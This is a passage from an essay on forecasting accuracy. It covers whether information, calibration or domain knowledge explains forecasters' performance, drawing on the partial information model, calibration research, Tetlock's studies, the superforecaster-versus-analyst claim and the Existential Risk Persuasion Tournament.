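| 40% | 79% | 12% | 0.185 |
| 60% | 89% | 30% | 0.148 |
| 80% | 98% | 52% | 0.102 |

(The expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over everything the forecaster might see, which works out at 1/4 − arcsin(δ)/2π.)

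All four are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in resolution, which varies only because they use different amounts of information. People who are equally good at turning facts into probabilities can therefore differ greatly in accuracy. Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 Beta somewhat resemble this case, since they differed far more in resolution than in calibration.

However, δ is the share of information a forecaster *uses*. Satopää and colleagues make no assumption about whether the forecaster never came across the rest or knew it and ignored it. Their example is someone who forecasts a president's re-election from economic indicators alone, whatever else is in the news. So an agent that finds the climate summit and gives it no weight has the same δ as one that never finds it. The model can therefore explain differences in accuracy without differences in aggregation skill partly because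 it counts neglected evidence as missing information. It cannot represent other aggregation mistakes, such as counting the same leak twice, because it assumes that every forecaster is calibrated.

### Why pooled forecasts are too cautious

Suppose Ines sees 20% of the signals and Tom sees 40%, and both get moderately good news. From the table, Ines forecasts 69% and Tom forecasts 79%, which average 74%. If their signals don't overlap, someone who has both sets can add the two sums to get 0.447 + 0.632 = 1.080. That person has seen 60% of the signals, so the right forecast is Φ(1.080 / √0.4), which is 96%.

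If Tom has seen everything Ines has, her forecast adds nothing and the right answer is his 79%. If he has seen half of her signals, it is 86%. The average is too low in both cases, but by how much depends on the overlap, which nobody can work out from one pair of forecasts. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two people each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The pooled answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

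Forecasting researchers had known for years that they could often improve an average forecast by pushing it towards 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. They mostly chose how far to push by trial and error. In the model, extremizing helps because each person stays closer to 50% for lack of evidence that someone else in the group may have. Satopää and colleagues prove that when forecasters use different amounts of information, their average (taken on the scale inside Φ) is more likely to be too cautious than too extreme. The average needs a bigger push as the group grows and its sources become more varied, and no push when everyone uses the same information.

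They tested the model on data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project named its best 1% of forecasters superforecasters. The test used 44 superforecasters and 123 questions from the tournament's second year, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Between 17 and 34 superforecasters answered each question. The method used only those answers, not the forecasters' past accuracy. It used the answers' distance from 50% to estimate how much information the forecasters had used, and the agreement among the answers to estimate how much of that information they shared.

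The simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.132. Averaging log odds, or averaging on the scale inside Φ, gave 0.128. The partial information method gave 0.123, with the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution of the four. The gain is modest, and Satopää and colleagues offer the test as an illustration rather than a full evaluation. The model also starts every event at 50%, but only 23 of the 123 events happened, so pushing forecasts away from 50% presumably meant pushing most of them towards "no", which was usually right.

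A bigger problem is that the test supports a way of pooling forecasts but doesn't show why the forecasters disagreed. Noise could also make an average too cautious. Someone who believes 97% and reports it with random error can miss by a lot on the low side but by at most three points on the high side. The average of many such reports will be too close to 50%, even if everyone has read the same documents.

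Satopää and colleagues have some further support. The average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute to team members knowing a lot and sharing what they know. Forecasters who rated their own expertise higher also seemed to need less extremizing. But teammates who discuss a question may also come to weigh the evidence in the same way, so the team result could come from shared judgments as well as shared facts. A later model, discussed below with the research on training, estimates bias, information and noise separately.

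### Does knowing more improve calibration?

The partial information model assumes that forecasters are well calibrated, but real people often aren't. If learning more about a subject were enough to improve their calibration, then even calibration, the part of forecasting that looks most like a skill of judgment, would depend on information. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied this in their 1977 paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* A review Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote the year before describes the experiments.

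In most of the experiments, people chose between two answers and then gave the probability that they had chosen correctly, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Some of the tasks were nearly impossible, such as judging whether a drawing was by a European or an Asian child, or predicting from a chart whether a stock's price would be higher or lower three weeks later. People were right 53% of the time on the drawings and 47% on the stocks, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

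Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked two groups whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. Both groups first studied ten similar samples, but only one group saw labels giving the writers' origins. That group got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other, which got 51%, though neither group had been taught anything about probability.

They also gave a general knowledge test to 50 psychology graduate students, then compared the students with the most and fewest right answers on the easy and hard questions. The weakest students were very overconfident on the hard questions, and the strongest were clearly underconfident on the easy ones. For the strongest students on hard questions and the weakest on easy ones, average confidence was within a few points of the share of right answers. Separate easy and hard tests, given to new groups of people, produced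 nearly the same results. Across 16 experiments, people were more confident when they knew more, but not by enough. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

The answer to the question in the paper's title is yes, up to a point. Overconfidence shrinks as people get more answers right, disappears when they get about 75% right, and turns into underconfidence above that. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

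Expertise made no difference to calibration beyond its effect on the number of right answers. Graduate students in psychology answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things, and got 76% right on both. They were no better calibrated on the psychology questions, although Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had thought that experts might have a better sense of the limits of their knowledge. On questions that both groups found equally hard, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the usual volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates.

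### Hard questions and trick questions

The hard-easy effect may result more from the tests than from the people who take them. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue that it can appear even when people with more and less knowledge are equally good at judging what they know.

One reason is that confidence on these tests can't go below 50% or above 100%. If a test is so hard that people get only half the answers right, any error in how they use the scale makes them look overconfident. If they get everything right, any error makes them look underconfident.

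Luck has a similar effect, because overconfidence is measured as average confidence minus the share of right answers. Suppose four people would each get 75% right in the long run, and each reports 75% confidence on average. On a short test, two get 80% and two get 70%. The first two look underconfident by 5 points and the other two overconfident by 5, although all four judge their knowledge perfectly.

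Merkle proves a more general version of this in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. The effect must appear whenever the share of right answers varies more from test to test than average confidence does, which is true of nearly any realistic test, even for someone who gives exactly the right probability on every question. Judges whose confidence is unrelated to the questions also show the effect, so it can't be used to distinguish good judges from terrible ones.

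Measured overconfidence also depends on how researchers choose the questions. Quiz writers like surprising facts, such as that potatoes come from the Andes and not from Ireland. Someone who makes a sensible guess from what they know about Irish food will be confidently wrong. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 95 sets of questions chosen by researchers in the usual way and 35 drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries of the world. People's average confidence was 73% on both kinds. They got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points on the chosen questions and by about 1 point on the random ones.

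Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had earlier objected that random questions are easier, so the hard-easy effect would explain the difference in overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared chosen and random sets on which people got the same share right, about 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty wasn't the whole explanation. They then took 17 random sets from their own laboratory and corrected for the ends of the confidence scale and for luck. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the share of right answers. Afterwards it fell by 2 points, which was not reliably different from zero.

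The corrections don't explain everything in the 1977 paper. Juslin and colleagues estimate that errors at the ends of the scale would make people about 6 points overconfident on a test where they get half the answers right. The trend in their data is about 12 points for random questions and 20 for chosen ones. Luck accounts for some of the rest, but people who couldn't tell European drawings from Asian ones could still have been well calibrated by saying 50% every time, and they didn't. Merkle's proof also covers only averages over whole tests, not how often people are right when they say 90%.

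I think knowledge makes people right more often, but there is only weak evidence that it also makes them better at judging how much they know.

This result only partly supports the view that information matters most. It doesn't show that good calibration follows from knowledge. But the general tendency to overconfidence, which many psychologists had treated as a flaw in human judgment, is nearly absent on randomly drawn questions, where people differ mainly in how much they know.

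Quiz questions also aren't forecasts, since the answers already exist. But Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to forecast 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as whether he would meet Mao. Although the students had no special knowledge of foreign affairs and no practice with probabilities, they were well calibrated, apart from forecasts near 0% and 100% and a dip at 70%. With only 15 events, their good calibration could easily be a result of which events the researchers picked.

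### What the view predicts

If accuracy depends mostly on information, forecasters who do more and better research should be more accurate, and differences in research should explain most of the gap between good and bad forecasters. Giving a forecaster relevant new facts should also improve accuracy, which researchers have since tested on AI systems. Most of the gap should disappear in a fixed-evidence test, where everyone gets the same documents and can't look for more. For example, if two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.05 when they do their own research and by 0.01 when they read the same documents, research accounts for about four-fifths of the difference.

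The Bank of Korea question is a small example of new information mattering more than the choice of model. Search lowered every model's forecast of a hold by at least 30 points, more than the 23 points that had separated the highest forecast from the lowest. The second run on the Brazilian bill is a counterexample, because the agent found out about the summit and its forecast barely changed.

The view is about why some forecasters do better than others, so it could hold despite the experiments by Edwards and Phillips. Those experiments may look like stronger evidence against it because the students had all the evidence in front of them and still revised too little. But if everyone revises too little by about the same amount, everyone loses accuracy, and differences in information could still explain why some forecasters are more accurate than others.

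The view that information matters most can't be tested until its defenders define information. If it means the evidence that forecasters use, as in the partial information model, no result could count against the view, because two people who read the same documents and disagree must have used different parts of them. The view is testable if information means the documents themselves, but a specialist on Brazil and a newcomer who read the same ten articles still differ in what they know, because the specialist also remembers how earlier bills fared. Any remaining gap between their forecasts could come from that prior knowledge or from how each of them weighed the articles.

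## The case that the two cannot be pulled apart

On a third view, nobody can divide the gap between the Brazil specialist and the newcomer into a part due to prior knowledge and a part due to better weighing of the articles. The specialist uses her memory of earlier bills to weigh the articles, so her knowledge and her weighing can only be measured together.

Bayes' rule makes the argument easy to state. Both of the probabilities in a likelihood ratio are claims about how barometers, unions or parliaments behave, and nobody can derive them from probability theory. The same is true of overlap. For two clues that may overlap, the full rule is:

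odds after both clues = odds before × ratio for clue A × ratio for clue B, given clue A

When two newspapers carry the same leak, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1, but a forecaster has to know that the reporters shared a source to recognize this. Choosing a starting probability also takes knowledge, because the forecaster has to decide whether to group a stalled recycling bill with all bills, environmental bills, or bills that industry has just agreed to support. After these judgments, only multiplication remains, which Edwards's systems left to a computer.

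### What a strike threat means

Suppose Mara and Jonas are forecasting whether dockworkers negotiating a contract at a port will strike. Both know that 4 of the last 20 negotiations ended in a strike, so both start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then the union threatens to strike.

Jonas used to follow an airline pilots' union that seldom made empty threats. He assumes that the dockworkers make threats before 90% of strikes and 10% of peaceful settlements, which gives a ratio of 9. His odds become 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Mara has followed the port for years and has seen the dockworkers make threats before every strike and about 75% of settlements. Her ratio is 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, so her odds become 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33 to 1, or 25%.

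The next day, both read that the members have voted for a strike. Jonas thinks such a vote is three times as likely before a strike as before a settlement, so he raises his odds to 6.75 to 1, or 87%. Mara knows that the union can't legally threaten a strike until its members have voted for one. She had already inferred the vote from the threat, so she stays at 25%.

Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and both have read the same news. If Mara is right, a chart of Jonas's forecasts over many negotiations would show severe overconfidence. That would look like poor probability judgment, but the cause would be that he lacks knowledge of this union. Someone who used his record to change each 69% to 25% would in effect be telling him how often the dockworkers bluff.

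Jonas could look up the union's record on threats, which Mara knew and he didn't, but that might not be enough for him to match her judgment. If the union elected a new leader last autumn, he would have to decide how far the old record still applies, and any fact he found about the leader would raise the same question. At some point he has to rely on a feel for the subject that nobody has written down as a list of facts.

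### Poker chips and weather charts

In the poker chip experiments, the contents of the bags determine the ratio for each chip, the draws are independent, and the researcher knows the right answer. Winkler and Murphy argued in a 1973 paper on laboratory experiments that real forecasting has none of these features. Forecasters usually have no model that everyone accepts, so there is no agreed answer to compare a forecast with.

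Winkler and Murphy also offered an explanation for conservatism. Everyday evidence is often repetitive or unreliable, and the situation it describes may be changing, so people have good reason to revise their estimates cautiously. They may bring this habit into the laboratory, where it is a mistake. In one experiment that Winkler and Murphy cite, people drew inferences from the heights of men and women instead of poker chips, and were only about half as conservative. Another experiment tested whether people were wrongly allowing for change and found that they apparently weren't, although Winkler and Murphy thought the setting was too artificial to settle the matter. They concluded that the evidence could not show whether conservatism exists in realistic forecasting.

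Their best evidence was an experiment by Murphy, Snapper and Peterson, who gave experienced weather forecasters sets of nine past weather charts. In one procedure, the forecasters looked at all nine charts and gave the probability of rain or snow. In the other, they gave a likelihood ratio for each chart, and the researchers combined the ratios with Bayes' rule. The direct judgments moved less from the starting point, as they had in Edwards's war game. This time the researchers could check them against real outcomes, and the direct judgments scored better on average. The calculated probabilities were apparently too extreme.

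The likely reason is that the nine charts overlap, since they all describe the same day's weather. If each chart has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying all nine takes even odds to 512 to 1, or 99.8%. If the charts contain only as much information as three independent ones, the right odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. The forecasters seem to have allowed for this overlap better than the formula did. A formula that used the ratio for each chart given the previous ones might have beaten them, but only people who knew a lot about weather charts could have supplied those ratios.

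### Weather forecasters at work

*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported three experiments in US National Weather Service offices. In Seattle and Great Falls, Montana, 15 forecasters gave a probability of rain or snow, looked at a computer's forecast, and then revised their probability. On average they moved about a fifth of the way towards the computer's forecast, and their scores hardly changed.

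It is hard to say whether a fifth was the right amount. The computer did slightly better than the forecasters at Great Falls and worse at Seattle. Murphy and Winkler planned to calculate the proper revision with Bayes' rule, but they knew only how the computer had performed overall, not how much it added to what the forecasters had already seen. They had to assume that the computer's forecast was independent of the forecasters' information. They also pointed out that the computer didn't yet handle local effects such as mountains well, so the forecasters may have had good reason to discount it. Even with about 3,600 forecasts and their outcomes, the researchers could not work out the correct weight without knowing more about the weather.

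Weather forecasters have a reputation for good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that the forecasters' probabilities were reliable. The 1973 results are more mixed. At Great Falls, the forecasters' probabilities averaged 20%, but it rained or snowed on only 12% of the occasions. When they said 20%, it happened 10% of the time, and when they said 60%, it happened 41% of the time. In Seattle, the forecasts averaged 35%, but the actual frequency was 28%. The experiment covered a single winter, so unusually dry weather could account for some of the gap.

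In Denver, two forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. The temperature fell inside those ranges 45% and 73% of the time. Two of their colleagues gave probabilities for ranges with fixed widths of 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit. Their probabilities averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time. Murphy and Winkler noted that even these two were less overconfident than people in many other experiments, and they credited the forecasters' knowledge of the weather. But all four had that knowledge, and the two who chose their own ranges were much better calibrated. With only two people using each method, the difference could come from the form of the question or from the people.

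### Bridge players

The psychologist Gideon Keren compared expert and amateur bridge players in 1987. In bridge, two pairs bid for the right to try to win a stated number of tricks, and the final bid is the contract. Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed, then compared their answers with the results. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

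Keren's explanation was that bridge players judge related items and get prompt feedback. Players face much the same question in every contract, so they can apply what they learn from one hand to the next, and they see the result within minutes. A general knowledge quiz covers unrelated topics, such as potatoes and kings, and people usually aren't told how they did. On this account, the experts became well calibrated by playing bridge and needed no separate training in probability.

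The study fits the view that the two can't be separated, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Experts know more about bridge than amateurs and have also had more practice at judging odds, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these matters. The hard-easy effect could also explain part of the difference if the amateurs' contracts failed more often. The most useful evidence would be the same experts' calibration on something other than bridge.

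*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a more general account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions quickly, but they agreed that the environment must contain cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and that the person must have had a chance to learn those cues. Bridge meets these conditions even though chance affects every hand, but stock picking doesn't, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price.

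The weight a cue deserves can depend heavily on the subject. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and found a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a careful reasoner who knew only about adult patients would have taken them as evidence against infection.

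Kahneman and Klein also thought that most professionals are expert in some parts of their job and not in others. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict ordinary rain and temperature better than hail. If skill varies this much within one job, a general talent for weighing evidence can't explain most of it. But hail may be harder to predict, and a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about it while rarely being able to give a probability far from the base rate.

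### The reply

People who think the skills are separate can accept that likelihood ratios are knowledge. They reply that forecasters also make mistakes that an observer can describe without knowing anything about the subject. One is inconsistency, which lowered the accuracy of Dawes's judges and which Kahneman and Klein call a major weakness of informal judgment.

Choosing the right base rate for a forecast about a port takes knowledge of ports, but the habit of looking for a base rate doesn't. Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, believed that clinicians did worse partly because they consistently ignored base rates, or how common each outcome was, when they discussed individual cases.

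On this account, Jonas could also have been less overconfident if he had recognized that he didn't know the dockworkers. He could have given equal chances to the union bluffing as often as Mara believes and to it behaving like the pilots. The chance of a threat before a strike would then be the average of 100% and 90%, which is 95%, and the chance of one before a settlement would be the average of 75% and 10%, which is 42.5%. The ratio would be 0.95 / 0.425 = 2.24, and his forecast would be 36%, much closer to Mara's 25% than to his original 69%.

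The calculation contains a trap that has nothing to do with ports. The average of 25% and 69% is 47%, and many people would stop there. But a union that threatens in most negotiations is more likely to have produced this threat than one that rarely does, so the threat itself should make Jonas suspect that he is dealing with bluffers. Somebody who sees this will probably see it in other subjects too. (The equal chances are themselves a judgment about unions, so the third view still has an answer, but a weaker one.)

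Murphy and Winkler's third experiment supports this side. In St. Louis, 14 forecasters gave the probability of rain at each of five gauges and of rain somewhere in the area. Rain at any gauge is rain in the area, so the area probability can't be lower than the highest gauge probability, but it was lower in 59 of 770 cases. In 685 cases the two were equal, which is possible but would mean that rain anywhere in the area was certain to reach the gauge with the highest probability. Rounding may explain many of the ties, since the gauge forecasts mostly had to be multiples of 10%, but it doesn't excuse the contradictions. These forecasters knew a great deal about rain and still broke a basic rule of probability. However, the Weather Service's public forecasts didn't use area probabilities, so the forecasters may have had little practice with them.

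### What would decide it

If every judgment about the weight of evidence counts as "knowledge", the two skills are inseparable by definition. But an employer still wouldn't know whether someone who weighs evidence well about ports will do so about interest rates. Finding out requires having the same people forecast in several unrelated subjects.

Winkler and Murphy proposed a measure that could help, though they meant it as a test for conservatism. Suppose a forecaster who should multiply the odds by a ratio LR multiplies them by LR^c instead. The forecaster underreacts to evidence if c is below 1 and overreacts if c is above 1. Researchers can estimate c without knowing the correct ratios. They take the ratio implied by each change in the forecaster's odds, raise it to the power 1/c, and find the value of c that gives the corrected forecasts the best score.

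If the skills are separate, a person's c should be similar across subjects, even if they know much more about some than others. Training in probability alone should also improve forecasts in every subject. If the skills can't be separated, c should vary by subject. Jonas would overreact to news about dockworkers but react about right to news about pilots, and the best remedy would be to teach him about the port.

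## Do domain experts forecast better than skilled generalists?

Researchers have mostly compared existing groups, such as intelligence analysts and volunteers who do well in tournaments, and have rarely compared forecasters who differ only in what they know. Two of the group comparisons became famous, but popular accounts of both go further than the data support.

### Inside and outside one's own field

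In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who made political and economic predictions for a living to put numbers on them. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper by Tetlock and others, gives the total as about 29,000 predictions from 284 people. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Jason Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field.

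Most of Tetlock's questions offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or gaining. Someone who knew nothing could give each outcome a one-third probability, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than this, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed the experts and both of these simple methods.

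Tetlock's experts also forecast events outside their own fields, and they did about as well as the specialists. Tetlock concluded that extra knowledge soon stops improving forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock thought this happened at around the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine, and that a doctorate or a professorship added almost nothing after that.

Tetlock's finding that "dilettantes" matched specialists is easy to misread. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed every study they could find on whether forecasters beat experts in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Leech later checked Tetlock's book and found that the dilettantes, a term Tetlock defines only in the last appendix, were themselves experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their precise area. The unsophisticated forecasters in the study were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse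 than the experts. The study is therefore good evidence that an economist can forecast an election about as well as a political scientist, but much weaker evidence about people whose only preparation is reading the news.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*. He argued that Tetlock left out questions on which a field has reached a consensus, which experts would have found too silly to answer, and that including them would have made the experts look better. Including them would presumably have widened the experts' lead over undergraduates more than their lead over other professionals, who would also know much of the consensus. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that using his book as a reason to ignore experts is a dangerous misreading of it.

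### Foxes and hedgehogs

Field and years of experience made little difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study, but style of thinking did. He called people who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who drew on many ideas and often qualified them foxes. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination (a score similar to resolution).

This could be a difference in aggregation, though foxes also looked for information in more places. Two other results point more directly to how the experts handled evidence. When events went against their views, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. When events supported their views, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required amount and foxes 60%, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*. Foxes therefore underreacted by about the same amount in both directions,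 whereas hedgehogs underreacted much more to evidence against their views.

The other result comes from pooling. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average fox forecast beat only about 70% of individual foxes. If hedgehogs had simply known less, averaging them should have left them behind. Instead their individual mistakes seem to have been large and in different directions, so they largely cancelled out. (Hedgehogs with different theories may also have known different things, so pooling could have combined their knowledge as well as cancelling their errors.)

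Extra knowledge sometimes made forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some participants whether Canada would break up, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The scenario probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. According to LeCompte's summary, imagining scenarios distorted experts' forecasts more than dilettantes'. Someone who knows a lot about Quebec can think of many believable ways for Canada to break up, and thinking of each one seems to make them judge it more probable.

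### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock's main study covered forecasts of up to about five years. A smaller exercise asked for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 of which countries' borders would change. They counted people as specialists if the topic was a large part of their work, and in 1997 they also required them to have written about it.

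| | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

On questions about nuclear weapons, specialists and others were almost equally well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution. They were better at telling Pakistan and North Korea from countries that never built a bomb. The partial information model predicts this pattern when some people know more and everyone is equally good at turning what they know into probabilities. On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage.

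The data are thin, though. The nuclear forecasts came from 47 people, 15 of them specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The calibration figures are crude because participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also asked how much the result depended on luck. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, which Tetlock and colleagues considered fairly plausible, but a nuclear war would have eliminated that lead.

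Expertise improved forecasts about weapons programmes but not about border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts can turn knowledge into accurate forecasts only if they get feedback on their accuracy, but this doesn't explain the difference, since neither topic provides much feedback. Perhaps weapons programmes take years and leave signs that specialists can learn to recognize, while borders often change after unexpected wars. Two topics are too few to test such explanations.

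### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. People have cited this claim ever since as proof that gifted amateurs forecast better than professionals.

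Leech and Yagudin traced the claim to an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA tournament manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They found no other study that could support it. Goldstein and colleagues used 139 questions from the tournament's third year, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so he must have relied on early or different data.

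The comparison was between US government analysts and volunteers from the Good Judgment Project. The analysts used points to trade contracts on future events in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, and each contract's price served as the group's probability. The volunteers typed in their probabilities directly. A formula combined the most recent forecasts of selected volunteers, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological test results, and then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0 or 1. The volunteers' pool had a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the analysts' market (lower is better). The pool's score was 34.7% lower before rounding.

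The same paper also reports that the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. So the same kind of volunteers looked worse than the analysts, about equal to them or a third better, depending on how the researchers pooled their forecasts. Nobody applied the best formula to the analysts, so we don't know how much of the gap would have remained. Goldstein and colleagues tried about twenty methods and reported the best one, but this probably matters less, because several others came within 2% of it.

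A reader pointed out under Leech and Yagudin's review that the winning pool drew on thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. On 14 March 2022, a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed to Yagudin that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. It was understandable to think otherwise, because a 2017 paper by the project's leaders had described the result as superforecasters beating analysts.

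In a published response, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment accepted that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and admitted that their website had added to the confusion. But they pointed out that in the project's fourth year, a market of only superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy from the winning formula on the same questions. They argued indirectly from this that if the formula beat the analysts' market in year three, superforecasters in a market would probably have beaten the analysts too.

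This argument is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and questions, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. If the argument holds, it is evidence against the idea that markets are simply a poor way to pool forecasts, because a market of well-chosen people did as well as the best formula.

Even if the volunteers had clearly beaten the intelligence analysts, that would not have shown that generalists forecast better than domain experts. Analysts specialize, and some may have forecast outside their specialties, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa predicts the price of the rouble. Nobody outside the government knows which analysts answered which questions. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on a different comparison, points out that the analysts in the market had volunteered, chosen their own topics and decided when to update, and that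 they got clear feedback on their accuracy. Analysts who write ordinary intelligence reports have none of these freedoms.

The scoring may also have favoured the volunteers. Leech and Yagudin note that the project's polls rewarded forecasters for their average daily score, which encourages exaggerated forecasts when a question can close early. Suppose a question can stay open for 100 days, and the event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day and no chance after that. If it happens, the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for one-hundredth of the score. The best first-day answer is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 / 100), or about 50%, even though the true chance is 1%. Unlike the traders in the two markets, the volunteers in the polls had a reason to learn this trick.

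*Too soon to tell* discusses a study that compared the analysts' market with written intelligence reports. Because the reports mostly gave no numbers, researchers asked readers to estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. The readers' average Brier scores on these estimates ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those whose own forecasts were more accurate also did better at this task (the correlation was 0.98). Since they all read the same reports, this looks like a difference in aggregation, but there were only five readers, and their own opinions may have influenced their estimates of what the reports implied.

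### Disease forecasts

Leech and Yagudin looked for studies that compared a pool of forecasters with a pool of experts, so that both sides benefited from averaging. They began with Tom McAndrew's studies of epidemic forecasts, but none of those made this comparison. The only one they found was an unpublished extension of work by Tara Kirk Sell and colleagues on infectious disease forecasts, in which the forecasters beat the experts by about 3%.

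With a difference of only 3%, the two groups were practically level. The best study that Leech and Yagudin found also reported similar performance from forecasters and health professionals. In the other studies, the experts had goals besides accuracy or there were too few of them to make a good pool. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they thought the evidence on experts was poor.

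### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the largest direct comparison, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual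 experts beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups.

The groups tied overall but made different mistakes. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. The first three are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

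| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, superforecasters much more so. Both were too optimistic about green technology, though superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

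In each of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. This habit could explain all of these results. If so, the overall parity depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more questions about AI might have put the experts ahead.

AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, but the specialists on climate technology also expected quick progress in their own field, and they were wrong. People who spend their careers on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the AI experts were partly lucky that theirs was the one that advanced quickly.

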